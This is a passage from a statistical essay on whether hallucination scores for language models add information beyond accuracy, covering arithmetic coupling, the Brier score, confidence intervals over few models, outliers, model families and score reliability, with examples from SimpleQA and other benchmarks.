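Someone who thinks correlated scores are redundant can accept everything about AA-Omniscience and still object that it is irrelevant, because the benchmark lets models abstain and its hallucination rate depends heavily on whether they do. They could add that such a rate naturally differs from accuracy, and that this doesn't show that a score that does correlate with accuracy is worth reporting.

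This reply is correct, and it rules out some scores entirely. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the error share is always 1 minus accuracy, so both measures rank models in the same order, and no penalty for wrong answers can change which model is chosen. By contrast, HaluEval's dialogue task has an 89.2% correlation with capability, which would leave about one pair of models in seven in a different order if the scores are roughly normal. Whether the task is worth reporting depends on how many of those reversals would recur on new questions, which can't be determined from AA-Omniscience.

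The reply is less convincing when the strong correlation comes from a particular set of models. On SimpleQA, the correlation was near-perfect across five OpenAI models, but not when two small ones were included. If OpenAI had dropped the error share column because of the first five, readers could not have seen that the small models were different.

Reporting an error share like this one also requires no extra questions or runs, because the grader already has to separate wrong answers from abstentions. A separate benchmark such as HaluEval requires maintaining its own questions and paying for its own runs, so its makers need better evidence that those reversals are real.

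## The case that the correlation follows from the formulas

A third view is that the −0.98 correlation between accuracy and error share across OpenAI's five models comes mostly from how the two scores are calculated. Both come from the same graded answers, and a question that a model gets right can't also count as an error. A correlation that arises because two scores share counts is called arithmetic coupling. It would appear whether or not knowledgeable models were better at declining to answer when unsure. The correlation therefore can't show that the error share is redundant or that it is a valid measure of hallucination.

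### What subtraction does to a correlation

Accuracy, error share and abstention rate add up to 1, so the error share is whatever the other two leave over:

w = 1 − c − a.

If models never abstain on a benchmark, a = 0 and w = 1 − c, so the correlation between accuracy and error share is exactly −1 for any set of models.

When models do abstain, the correlation depends on how much they differ in abstaining. Write σ_c and σ_a for the standard deviations of accuracy and abstention across models, and suppose that abstention has nothing to do with accuracy. The covariance of c and w (the average product of their distances from the mean) is then −σ_c², which comes entirely from the −c inside w. The variance of w is σ_c² + σ_a². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

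r = −σ_c / √(σ_c² + σ_a²).

Here is the result when accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points:

| Standard deviation of abstention | Correlation of accuracy with error share |
|---|---|
| 0 points | −1.00 |
| 5 points | −0.95 |
| 15 points | −0.71 |
| 30 points | −0.45 |

A correlation of −0.95 may therefore mean only that the sampled models hardly differ in how often they abstain. It doesn't require any link between knowing a lot and admitting ignorance.

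OpenAI's five models are a sample of this kind. The standard deviation is 12.5 points for their accuracy and 2.9 points for their abstention rate, and for these values the formula gives a correlation of −0.97. The first section noted that accuracy predicts each model's error share to within about four points. A much cruder rule, which subtracts the model's accuracy and the five models' average abstention rate of 3.4% from 100%, does equally well. For gpt-5-main, the rule gives an error share of 51%, and the true figure is 47%.

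If abstention and accuracy are themselves correlated, at ρ, the formula becomes

r = −(σ_c + ρσ_a) / √(σ_c² + σ_a² + 2ρσ_cσ_a).

With the two small models included, abstention has a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of −0.78 with accuracy, which changes the correlation between error share and accuracy to +0.15. Everything in the formula except the spread in accuracy describes abstention. Once accuracy is known, the error share and the abstention rate give the same information.

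If models differ in accuracy at all, accuracy must also correlate negatively with at least one of the other two shares, because its covariances with w and a add up to −σ_c².

### Changing the denominator

The conditional hallucination rate, h = w / (1 − c), avoids the subtraction problem. Four models that know different amounts would all have h = 0.5 if each gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right and abstained on the rest.

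| Accuracy | Error share | Wrong given attempted | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| 40% | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 11% | 50% |

All four models have the same tendency to abstain, but only the conditional rate stays constant across them. From the first model to the last, the error share falls by three quarters, and wrong given attempted falls by even more.

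But the rate's denominator still depends on accuracy, so the rate gets noisier as models improve. On a test with N questions, its standard error is roughly √(h(1 − h) / (N(1 − c))), where h is the true rate and c is accuracy. With 1,000 questions and a true rate of 50%, that is 2 points for a model with 50% accuracy and 7 points for a model with 95%. The second model's rate is based on 50 questions, so if the grader changes its verdict on five of them, the rate can move by 10 points.

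The conditional rate is also independent of accuracy only if "behaving alike" means that models abstain on the same share of the questions they don't answer correctly. If every model instead abstains on 10% of all questions, a model with 50% accuracy has a conditional rate of 80%, and one with 80% accuracy has a conditional rate of 50%. The first definition seems more natural for hallucination, since a model has little reason to abstain on questions it can answer. But it is an assumption, and anyone who claims to have removed the coupling should say which assumption they made.

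### An old problem in statistics

Statisticians have known about this kind of correlation since 1897, when Karl Pearson described it in measurements of organs. If three unrelated quantities x, y and z have the same spread relative to their averages, the ratios x/z and y/z will correlate at about 0.5, because a small z makes both of them large. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives an example using measurements of three bones of the human skeleton. Even if the measurements are grouped in threes at random, the ratios of two of the bones to the third will correlate positively, probably at close to 0.5.

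Pearson called this "spurious correlation" and wanted researchers to report how much of it their indices would produce. Surgeons came across the problem again much later. Archie (1981), in *Mathematic coupling of data*, described four ways calculated variables can share components and called this a common source of error.

The closest parallel to accuracy and error share comes from research on strokes. Several studies had found that patients' scores soon after a stroke predicted 80% to 90% or more of the variance in their recovery, measured as the later score minus the early one. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Recovery after stroke* that the early score is therefore on both sides of the correlation. If the two scores are unrelated and equally variable, the early score still correlates with recovery at −0.71. If the later scores vary much less than the early ones, the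 correlation approaches −1.

The same algebra applies to language models. The error share is the attempt rate (the share of questions attempted) minus accuracy (the share answered correctly), just as recovery is the later score minus the early one.

Hope and colleagues also prove that predicting recovery from early scores with a best-fitting line gives exactly the same errors as predicting the later score that way. For OpenAI's five models, this means accuracy predicts the error share no better, in percentage points, than it predicts abstention. Yet accuracy's correlation with the error share is −0.98, and with abstention only 0.27. The first correlation is much stronger because error shares vary much more across the models than abstention rates do, so misses of the same size are smaller relative to that variation.

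In one of their simulations, every patient gained 33 points on a 66-point scale, with scores capped at the maximum. Early scores still correlated with recovery at −0.90. Randomly reassigning the later scores among the patients barely changed the correlation, to −0.88.

Comparing a correlation with zero can even lead researchers to the opposite of the correct conclusion. In *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, Tu (2016) reanalysed data on 47 gum lesions treated with surgery. The depth of the gum pocket before surgery correlated at 0.354 with the percentage reduction afterwards. This is significantly different from zero, which suggests that deeper pockets improved by a larger percentage. But the depth before surgery is also used to calculate the percentage, and Tu calculated that the correlation would be 0.63 if surgery reduced pockets of every depth by the same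 percentage on average. The observed correlation is significantly below 0.63, so deeper pockets had improved by a smaller percentage.

### The Brier score

Coupling can be harder to spot in scores that use a model's confidence. A calibrated model's stated confidence matches its success rate, so it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Hallucinations are often confident errors, so it makes sense to measure calibration alongside them.

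A popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability a model gave and what turned out to be true (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two terms. If C is the model's confidence in an answer and p is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right, then

Brier score = average of (p − C)² + average of p(1 − p).

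The first term is calibration error, and its square root is called RMS calibration error. The second is refinement, which is zero if the answers at each confidence level are either all right or all wrong. For a model that is nearly always right, p is close to 1, so refinement is close to zero.

Suppose model A is 60% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B is 70% confident in every answer but is right 90% of the time, so its calibration is off by 20 points. Its Brier score is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, which is much better than A's. A reader who used the Brier score to measure calibration would wrongly conclude that B is better calibrated.

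Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real models. They correlated accuracy with both measures, setting the signs so that a positive correlation means more accurate models look better calibrated.

| Measure | MMLU, chat models | ImageNet, image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The contrast was even larger for base models on MMLU, at 98.6% and 2.5%. Changing the dataset or rescaling the models' confidence made little difference. Both rows come from the same models and answers, so most of the 95.5% must come from the refinement term, not from calibration improving along with knowledge.

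Ren and colleagues recommend replacing the Brier score with RMS calibration error. That is sensible if the aim is to isolate calibration, but RMS calibration error can also be coupled with accuracy. If every model were 95% confident in everything, each model's calibration error would be 95% minus its accuracy (for any model below 95%), and the correlation would be perfect. As with abstention, the correlation is less than perfect only because models differ in their confidence.

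The other reason is that refinement improves with accuracy, but it also improves when a model gives high confidence to its right answers and low confidence to its wrong ones, which is much of what people want from a model's confidence scores. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which 30% of its answers are wrong.

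### Three hallucination rates that agree

Researchers sometimes support a hallucination score by showing that it agrees with other versions of itself. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. They compared each list of names with the true one and counted the matches (M), the invented names (H) and the real authors the model left out (U). From these counts they built three hallucination rates:

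- one minus the matches as a share of the longer list;
- the errors of both kinds as a share of all the different names, (H + U) / (M + H + U);
- a harmonic version that is high when a model both invents and omits authors.

The three measures correlated with one another at 0.98 or higher. Zhong and colleagues use this to show that their findings don't depend on which formula they chose. It is good evidence for that, but it isn't independent evidence that any of the three measures hallucination.

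An example with one paper shows why the rates agree. Suppose the paper has four authors and a model lists four names, two of them right. The rates are 50%, 67% and 50%. Whenever the model lists as many names as there are authors, H equals U, so the first and third rates are identical, and if both are x, the second is 2x / (1 + x). Zhong and colleagues also calculated the share of listed names that were invented and the share of true authors left out. These differed by only 0.007 on average, as one would expect if the lists were usually about the right length. If the name-matching program had a fault, such as failing to recognise initials, all the rates would be wrong together but would still agree.

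The first two rates are close to inverted accuracy scores. Zhong and colleagues note that the second is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of how much two lists overlap. A model that declined to name anybody would have no matches and no invented names, yet both rates would be 100%, the same as for a model that made up every name.

Their main result doesn't have this problem. The hallucination rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. Citation counts come from a separate database and aren't part of M, H or U, so the formulas couldn't have produced that relationship.

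### Comparing the correlation with a simulated baseline

If zero is the wrong comparison, researchers need to know what correlation the formulas would produce on their own. Simulation is the easiest way to find out, and ecologists have used it. *When is a correlation between non-independent variables “spurious”?* (2004) has simulations of four common cases, including X + Y against Y, with different sample sizes and amounts of variability.

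For accuracy and error share, the check could go like this:

1. Keep each model's measured accuracy.
2. Shuffle the conditional hallucination rates among the models, so that readiness to guess has no connection with accuracy.
3. Calculate each model's new error share as h(1 − c), and correlate the new error shares with accuracy.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and see where the real correlation falls among the results.

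Shuffling the abstention rates can create impossible models. One of OpenAI's seven models answers 55% of the questions correctly, and another abstains on 58%. A model with both rates would have an error share of −13%.

For the five OpenAI models, every possible shuffle gives a correlation of about −0.95 or stronger, so the observed correlation of −0.98 is no evidence that the more accurate models are better or worse at abstaining.

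For all seven models, the shuffled correlations average about −0.5, and only about 6% of them are as high as the real +0.15. The real correlation is close to zero but well above this baseline, which hints that the less accurate models in this group guess less readily, as the table of abstention rates also suggests. This is only a hint because the evidence depends on two small models from the same family.

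The baseline depends on what the simulation treats as unrelated. The geologist Felix Chayes worked out baselines for many kinds of ratio by assuming that the original measurements were uncorrelated. Tu criticises this assumption because a patient's measurements before and after treatment usually are correlated. Readiness to guess may also be related to accuracy, and the shuffle only shows what the correlation would look like if it weren't.

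The check is also needed only when both scores come from the same answers, so it doesn't apply to the 81.2% correlation that Ren and colleagues report for TruthfulQA.

### Whether a coupled score is still a useful summary

A defender of the error share can accept all of this algebra and still find the metric useful. A user who switches from o4-mini to o3 gets 29 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. If the user only wants fewer errors, it doesn't matter whether o3 knows more or guesses less.

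Some scores are coupled with accuracy on purpose. The Omniscience Index subtracts the error share, w, from accuracy, c. If no answers are partly correct, c − w = 2c + a − 1, where a is the abstention share, so accuracy effectively counts twice. Even if abstention varied as much as accuracy and was uncorrelated with it, the index would correlate with accuracy at +0.89. Jackson and colleagues wanted one number for how useful a model's answers are, and that number should rise when a model knows more. The Brier score can be defended in a similar way, because someone who acts on a model's stated probabilities benefits from both calibration and refinement. Ren and colleagues also accept that the score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model.

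Stroke researchers have had much the same argument. Hope and colleagues argue that the correlations don't demonstrate the proportional theory of recovery, though they don't claim the theory is wrong. A later reply, *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, calls coupling one of several "supposed confounds".

I think the defence justifies reporting a coupled score, which can be exactly what a user needs, but the score's correlation with accuracy still can't count as evidence that knowledge reduces guessing. It also matters whether readers can undo the coupling. Anyone with OpenAI's two columns can recover the abstention rate by subtraction, but splitting a published Brier score into calibration and refinement requires the model's confidence in each answer, which developers rarely release.

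## How far a correlation over few models or tasks can be trusted

The correlation of −0.98 between accuracy and error share comes from five OpenAI models, and adding two more changed it to +0.15. Regardless of how much the formulas affect it, a correlation over so few models is only a rough estimate of the correlation in a larger set of similar models.

### How wide the interval is

A 95% confidence interval shows how rough the estimate is. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Correlations need special treatment because r can't go past 1. If the true correlation is 0.9, a small sample may easily give 0.6 but can't give 1.2, so the errors are lopsided. The Fisher transformation deals with this by stretching the scale near its ends:

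z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

On the Fisher z scale, the errors in a correlation r are roughly normal, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of z, and both ends are then converted back to correlations. With six models and r = 0.9, z is 1.47 and the margin is 1.96/√3, or 1.13. The interval is 0.34 to 2.60 on the z scale, which converts to correlations of 0.33 to 0.99.

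| Models | 95% interval if r = 0.9 | 95% interval if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 | −0.81 to 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | −0.70 to 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | −0.63 to 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.72 to 0.97 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| 26 | 0.79 to 0.95 | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 | −0.28 to 0.28 |

With six models, an r of 0.9 is compatible with two scores sharing nearly all their variance or about a tenth of it. The last column shows that an observed r of 0 is compatible with a true correlation as strong as the one between TruthfulQA and general capability. This supports the warning from Wang and colleagues that finding no relationship doesn't prove a score is distinct.

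Spearman's correlation has a wider interval. The usual adjustment multiplies the margin by √(1 + r²/2), which lowers the bottom of the first interval in the table from 0.33 to 0.13. For the 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues used, TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.812 has an adjusted interval of about 0.58 to 0.92. The written-answer truthful score's correlation of 0.328 has an interval of about −0.08 to 0.64. Their threshold for a low correlation, 0.40, is well inside that second interval, so the score's true correlation could be on either side of it.

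Researchers who compare benchmarks often work with fewer models than this. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen, and cites the advice in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) to use at least ten. It puts the standard error of a rank correlation over fifteen models at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so fifteen models are enough to tell strong agreement from little or none, but not much more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes rank correlations among 15 benchmarks and accepts pairs that share as few as five models. If every pair shared exactly five models and no two benchmarks were related, about nine of the 105 pairs would have a rank correlation of ±0.9 or stronger by chance.

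### What resampling adds

The Fisher method assumes that both scores are roughly normal across models and that the models are independent draws from one population. Bootstrapping needs only the second assumption. It draws a new set of the same size from the models at hand, allowing repeats, recalculates the correlation, and does this a few thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these correlations.

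The most careful tests of this method come from research on automatic summarization. Researchers there judge metrics by how well their scores correlate with human ratings across summarization systems. One such metric is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared bootstraps that redraw the systems, the input documents, or both. On one dataset with 16 systems and 100 documents, redrawing both gave an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's Kendall correlation with human ratings. Kendall's correlation is based on how many pairs of systems the metric and the human raters put in the same order. At the bottom of that interval, they would disagree on more than half of all pairs.

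To test the intervals, they split the systems and documents in half, calculated an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. Across 1,000 splits of each of three datasets, intervals calculated by redrawing only the documents contained it 58% to 70% of the time. The rate was 82% to 98% when both systems and documents were redrawn, and 72% to 87% with the Fisher method.

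Deutsch and colleagues treat 95% as the target, which is too strict. The second half has its own sampling error, so even a perfect 95% interval for the true correlation would contain a new estimate only about 83% of the time. By that standard, the Fisher method did reasonably well on two of the three datasets, and the clear failure was the method that resamples only the documents. The equivalent mistake for hallucination scores is to resample only the questions and treat the models as fixed. A benchmark with thousands of questions can still give a very uncertain correlation if only six models were tested on it.

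Intervals of this kind don't account for a change in the population. In the R-Judge example, specificity correlated with capability at 0.85 over the first nine models and at 0.16 over all twenty. The lower end of the interval around 0.85 is between 0.3 and 0.45, depending on the type of correlation, so the interval excludes 0.16. The correlation most likely fell because the eleven added models were unlike the first nine.

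### One weak model can produce the whole correlation

Suppose four models have these scores for accuracy and for avoiding hallucination: (60, 70), (62, 68), (64, 72) and (66, 70). Their correlation is 0.32. Adding one much weaker model at (20, 20) raises it to 0.99.

Pearson's r is based on the sum of the products of each model's deviations from the two averages, so a model far from both averages dominates the sum. Here the weak model supplies 80% of it. The new r accurately describes the five models, since the weak one is worse on both measures, but it gives a buyer choosing among the other four no new information about them. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so it rises less, from 0.32 to 0.67.

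This problem arose some years ago in machine translation, where the annual conference tests automatic metrics by correlating them with human ratings of the competing systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 results. For English to German, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings over 22 systems, but −0.01 without two outlying systems. The correlation for BLEU, long the field's standard metric, fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

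Outliers can also hide a relationship. For Gujarati to English, most metrics gave one outlying system too high a score, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues therefore warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers. They also identify outliers from the human ratings alone. A system should not be removed just because the metric and the raters disagree sharply on it, since that disagreement is evidence that the metric has failed.

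Their rule divides each system's distance from the median by 1.483 times the median distance, and treats any value above 2.5 as an outlier. Applied to accuracy, it catches the weak model in the invented example, whose value is 14, but not o4-mini among the five OpenAI models, whose value is only 1.9. With so few models, it is simpler to leave out each one in turn. The correlation of −0.98 weakens to −0.85 without o4-mini, and stays at −0.97 or stronger when any other single model is left out.

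### A narrower range of models gives a weaker correlation

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a hallucination score correlates with accuracy at 0.95 across a very mixed set of models, and the standard deviation is 15 points for accuracy and 10 points for the hallucination score. The part of the hallucination score that accuracy predicts then has a standard deviation of 9.50 points, and the rest has a standard deviation of 3.12 points.

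Now keep only models whose accuracy is spread a third as widely, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The predictable part shrinks to 3.17 points, but the rest is still 3.12, so the correlation falls to 3.17 / √(3.17² + 3.12²), or about 0.71. In general, if u is the new spread of accuracy divided by the old one,

r_new = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

A hallucination score usually correlates less strongly with accuracy among models that perform similarly than among models that vary widely, an effect called range restriction. Both correlations can be correct, and accuracy can predict the hallucination score to within the same number of points in both sets of models. An error of 3 points matters little when the models' scores differ by 30 points, but it matters a lot when they differ by 5. The formula that corrects for range restriction assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter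 everywhere.

Ren and colleagues report correlations across chat models of very different sizes, so these correlations would probably be weaker among current leading models.

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that new summarization systems in the papers they surveyed beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE points. For pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, ROUGE had almost no correlation with human judgement, although the correlation was much higher over all pairs.

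A weak correlation among the best few models can still be due to chance. Earlier work on the 2019 translation results found that metrics correlated poorly, sometimes negatively, with human ratings of the top four systems, which suggested that the metrics fail on high-quality translations. Mathur and colleagues checked this by computing the correlation for every four consecutively ranked systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −1 for the top four systems and 1 for those ranked second to fifth. The researchers found no consistent trend with quality and concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell. A correlation computed only on the models of interest therefore needs its own confidence interval. With ten models and r = 0.71, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.93.

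### Models from one family are not separate evidence

All these intervals are calculated as if each model were an independent observation, but many models are closely related. A developer may release four sizes of one model, trained on much the same data and to decline questions in the same situations. If those models happen to combine high accuracy with frequent guessing, the combination appears four times in the table and looks like four independent pieces of evidence for a pattern.

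Suppose a hallucination metric and accuracy have a correlation of 0.9 across 24 models, four from each of six families. If models in the same family were no more alike than models from different families, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.78 to 0.96. If models in the same family were identical, there would be only six independent observations, and the interval would be 0.33 to 0.99. The correct interval is normally between these two.

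A bootstrap over model families estimates how much the correlation would vary with a different sample of families. It draws whole families, with repeats allowed, and keeps every model in each family it draws. The more the families differ, the more the correlation varies across draws. If models in the same family have similar hallucination and accuracy scores, the resulting interval is wider than one from drawing single models.

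The seven OpenAI models are an extreme example. Accuracy and error share correlate at +0.79 among the four GPT-5 models and at −0.99 among the three older ones. A bootstrap that resamples these two groups draws the older group twice in a quarter of samples, the GPT-5 group twice in another quarter, and one of each in the remaining half, which gives the same +0.15 as the full set of seven. The interval is therefore −0.99 to +0.79, nearly the whole possible range. Treating the seven models as independent gives an interval of −0.68 to +0.81.

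Two families are far too few for a reliable bootstrap, because it can only resample the families it has. Even with five or six, the interval tends to be too narrow. OpenAI developed all seven models, so they could count as a single family, and then no resampling could show how other developers' models would behave.

Another option is to average each family into one point, or keep one model from each. This is easier to explain, but it discards the comparisons within families, which are useful because they hold the developer's methods roughly constant. Unrelated models released around the same time can also be alike, because developers copy each other's training methods. Desai and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the era of the models.

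### Models, tasks and single answers

A correlation can also mislead when readers apply it at the wrong level. Correlating accuracy and hallucination across models shows whether more accurate models hallucinate less. Correlating them across tasks shows whether a model hallucinates less on the subjects it knows best, and correlating them across individual answers or images shows whether the two kinds of failure occur together. In each case n is the number of things compared, so a study of one model on 40 topics has 40 points but provides no evidence about other models.

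The results can have opposite signs. Among the four GPT-5 models, accuracy and error share correlate at +0.79. But a single answer can't be both correct and wrong, so across the answers of any one model the correlation between being correct and being wrong is

−√(cw / ((1 − c)(1 − w))),

which can't be positive. It is −0.90 for gpt-5-thinking and −0.24 for gpt-5-thinking-nano. Drawing conclusions about individual cases from a correlation between group averages is known as the ecological fallacy. Even when the signs agree, the sizes can differ. In one of the 2021 simulations by Deutsch and colleagues, ROUGE-1 correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 across systems and about 0.3 across summaries of the same document.

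A related problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Here are two invented model families, one that often declines to answer and one that rarely does.

| Family | Accuracy | Error share |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20%, 30%, 40% | 25%, 20%, 15% |
| Eager | 40%, 50%, 60% | 50%, 45%, 40% |

Within each family, the more accurate model makes fewer errors, and the correlation is −1. Over all six models it is +0.54, because the eager family has both higher accuracy and more errors. A developer of either family who relied on the combined correlation would wrongly expect its more accurate models to make more errors.

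*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) reports a correlation across individual images. Some researchers think that models that take images as input hallucinate objects because they are bad at relating the parts of a scene to each other. If so, a model should hallucinate objects in the same images where it gets relations wrong. Chodavarapu scored three models on questions about positions, colours, counts and parts in 200 images, and measured hallucination by asking one of the three, LLaVA-1.5-7B, up to six yes/no questions per image about whether an object was there.

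The correlation was about −0.05 for each of the three models, with an interval of −0.19 to 0.09. With 200 images, the interval is narrow enough to exclude even a moderate correlation between the two scores as measured. But each image has only about two accuracy questions, so the accuracy scores are noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. For two of the models, the correlation also compares one model's accuracy with another model's hallucinations. Chodavarapu acknowledges both problems and claims only to have found no evidence for a link. The correlation is across images, so it doesn't show whether more accurate models hallucinate less.

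### A claim of no correlation over ten models

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim about models. In its benchmark, DDR-Bench, a model explores a database without being given a question and writes up what it finds. Accuracy is the share of facts on a hidden checklist that the write-up supports. The databases contain company accounts (10-K), hospital records (MIMIC) and wearable-sensor data (GLOBEM).

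Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" in an unusual sense, to mean a true statement that the model couldn't have worked out from the data it saw. They worried that models might score well by remembering facts from training, so they had 1,850 findings checked for such statements. They call hallucination rate and accuracy "essentially uncorrelated", reporting correlations of 0.125 for 10-K, 0.056 for MIMIC and −0.046 for GLOBEM.

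The paper doesn't state how many models each correlation rests on, but that number can be worked out from the correlation, r, and its p-value. The p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the true one were zero. With four models, it equals 1 minus the size of r. For 10-K, the size of r is 0.125 and the published p-value is 0.88, which suggests four models, since 1 − 0.125 is 0.875.

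There were in fact ten models. Averaging each model's four published accuracy figures on each database, then correlating the averages with the published hallucination rates, reproduces all three coefficients. With ten models, the p-value is 0.73 for an r of 0.125 and 0.88 for an r of 0.056, so the paper swaps the first two p-values.

| Database | r | Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-K | 0.125 | 10 | −0.55 to 0.70 |
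| MIMIC | 0.056 | 10 | −0.59 to 0.66 |
| GLOBEM | −0.046 | 10 | −0.66 to 0.60 |

Ten models give a more precise estimate than four, but each interval still includes correlations from −0.5 to 0.6. On GLOBEM, six of the ten models had no hallucinations, so the coefficient depends heavily on the other four. The figures are compatible with no relationship, but they aren't enough to rule one out.

Liu and colleagues have better evidence for their practical conclusion that memorised facts hardly inflate the scores. No model's average hallucination rate was above 6%. In the company accounts, models often added outside events such as acquisitions, but these earned no credit on the checklist. The result may not apply to hallucination more generally, because a false statement doesn't count as a hallucination under this definition.

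### What to report with a correlation

Someone who publishes a correlation between a hallucination score and accuracy can prevent most of these misreadings at little cost. For accuracy and error share on SimpleQA, the main figures would look like this:

| | First five models | All seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Models (developers) | 5 (1) | 7 (1) |
| Pearson's r | −0.98 | +0.15 |
| 95% Fisher interval | −1.00 to −0.71 | −0.68 to +0.81 |
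| r with one model left out | −0.99 to −0.85 | −0.15 to +0.76 |
| r among models with at least 40% accuracy | −0.85 (4 models) | −0.85 (4 models) |

The number of model families should be reported with the number of models, along with a bootstrap over families if there are enough of them. Here the Fisher intervals are probably too narrow, because all seven models come from one developer. Both scores come from the same answers, so the intervals should be compared with the shuffled baseline from the previous section, not with zero.

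The leave-one-out row shows that o4-mini affects the correlation at least as much as the two small models do. Without it, the correlation over the remaining six is +0.76. This is because o4-mini has by far the highest error share, while the two small models sit apart with low scores on both measures. A scatter plot would show this, and it is worth including even when the interval is narrow, because very different patterns can have the same r, as Mathur and colleagues point out.

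The last row is for readers who would only consider the more accurate models. Its interval runs from −1.00 to +0.61, which is too wide to be useful. These readers have only four models to choose from, so they can ignore the correlation and compare the four error shares directly.

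## Whether the part accuracy leaves unexplained is signal or noise

Suppose a hallucination score, reversed so that higher is better, correlates with accuracy at 0.85 across several hundred models, enough that sample size is not a concern. Accuracy then leaves 28% of the variance in the hallucination score unexplained. We can't tell from the size of the correlation whether that 28% is a lasting difference between models, such as how readily they guess, or luck in which questions were on the test and what each model happened to answer.

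### Correcting a correlation for noise

What's missing is the reliability of each score, meaning the share of its variance across models that would recur on a fresh set of comparable questions. Noise in either score weakens the correlation between them. A correction devised by Charles Spearman, whose name is also on the rank correlation, estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

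noise-corrected correlation = r / √(R_c × R_h),

where R_c is the reliability of accuracy and R_h that of the hallucination score. Here are two invented cases.

| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Reliability of accuracy | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reliability of the hallucination score | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Noise-corrected correlation | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Variance that accuracy leaves unexplained | 28% | 10% |
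| Share of the unexplained part that is stable | 2% | 80% |

The first score is fully redundant with accuracy, although its lower correlation makes it look more distinct than the second. Most of the variation in the second score that accuracy doesn't explain would recur on new questions.

The last row follows from the others. Noise enters the unexplained part through the hallucination score's own error, 1 − R_h, and through the error in accuracy, which adds r²(1 − R_c). So

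stable share = 1 − [(1 − R_h) + r²(1 − R_c)] / (1 − r²).

For the second score, that is 1 − (0.010 + 0.009) / 0.0975, or about 80%.

The stable share also limits how much a score can help predict anything else. According to *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008), adding a new score to an existing one can't increase the explained share of an outcome's variance by more than the reliability of the part of the new score that the existing one leaves unexplained. The first score could therefore add at most two percentage points to the explained share of variance in, say, false citations. The second could add at most 80 points, though it might add far less.

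### Where the noise comes from

If a model answers each of N questions once, its accuracy c has an error variance of roughly c(1 − c)/N. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points on 100 questions and 0.8 points on SimpleQA's 4,326. Whether an error of that size is large depends on how much the models differ in accuracy.

| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Reliability, 100 questions | Reliability, 4,326 questions |
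|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 0.86 | above 0.99 |
| 3 points | 0.26 | 0.94 |

A benchmark can therefore be reliable for a mixed set of models and much less reliable for the leading few.

The formula somewhat overstates the noise because every model answers the same questions. An easy set raises all the scores together, which doesn't affect a correlation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the gap between two models has an error variance of about c(1 − c)/N, about half what it would be if the two models' errors were independent.

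Some of this noise comes from the choice of questions and some from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. In comparisons between pairs of models, Wang usually found that varying answers contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from varying answers. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise from varying answers, but reducing the noise from the choice of questions takes more questions.

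Repeating a benchmark on the same questions measures only part of the noise. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times on AA-Omniscience and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in each model's index, which they give as their reason for running every other model only once. They don't state the scale, but 0.005 is probably a fraction, equivalent to about half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100, because changing a single answer among 6,000 questions moves the published index by at least 0.017 points. That variation is small, but it doesn't include the variation that comes from which 6,000 questions the benchmark happens to contain.

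### Why the correction fails for correct and wrong counts

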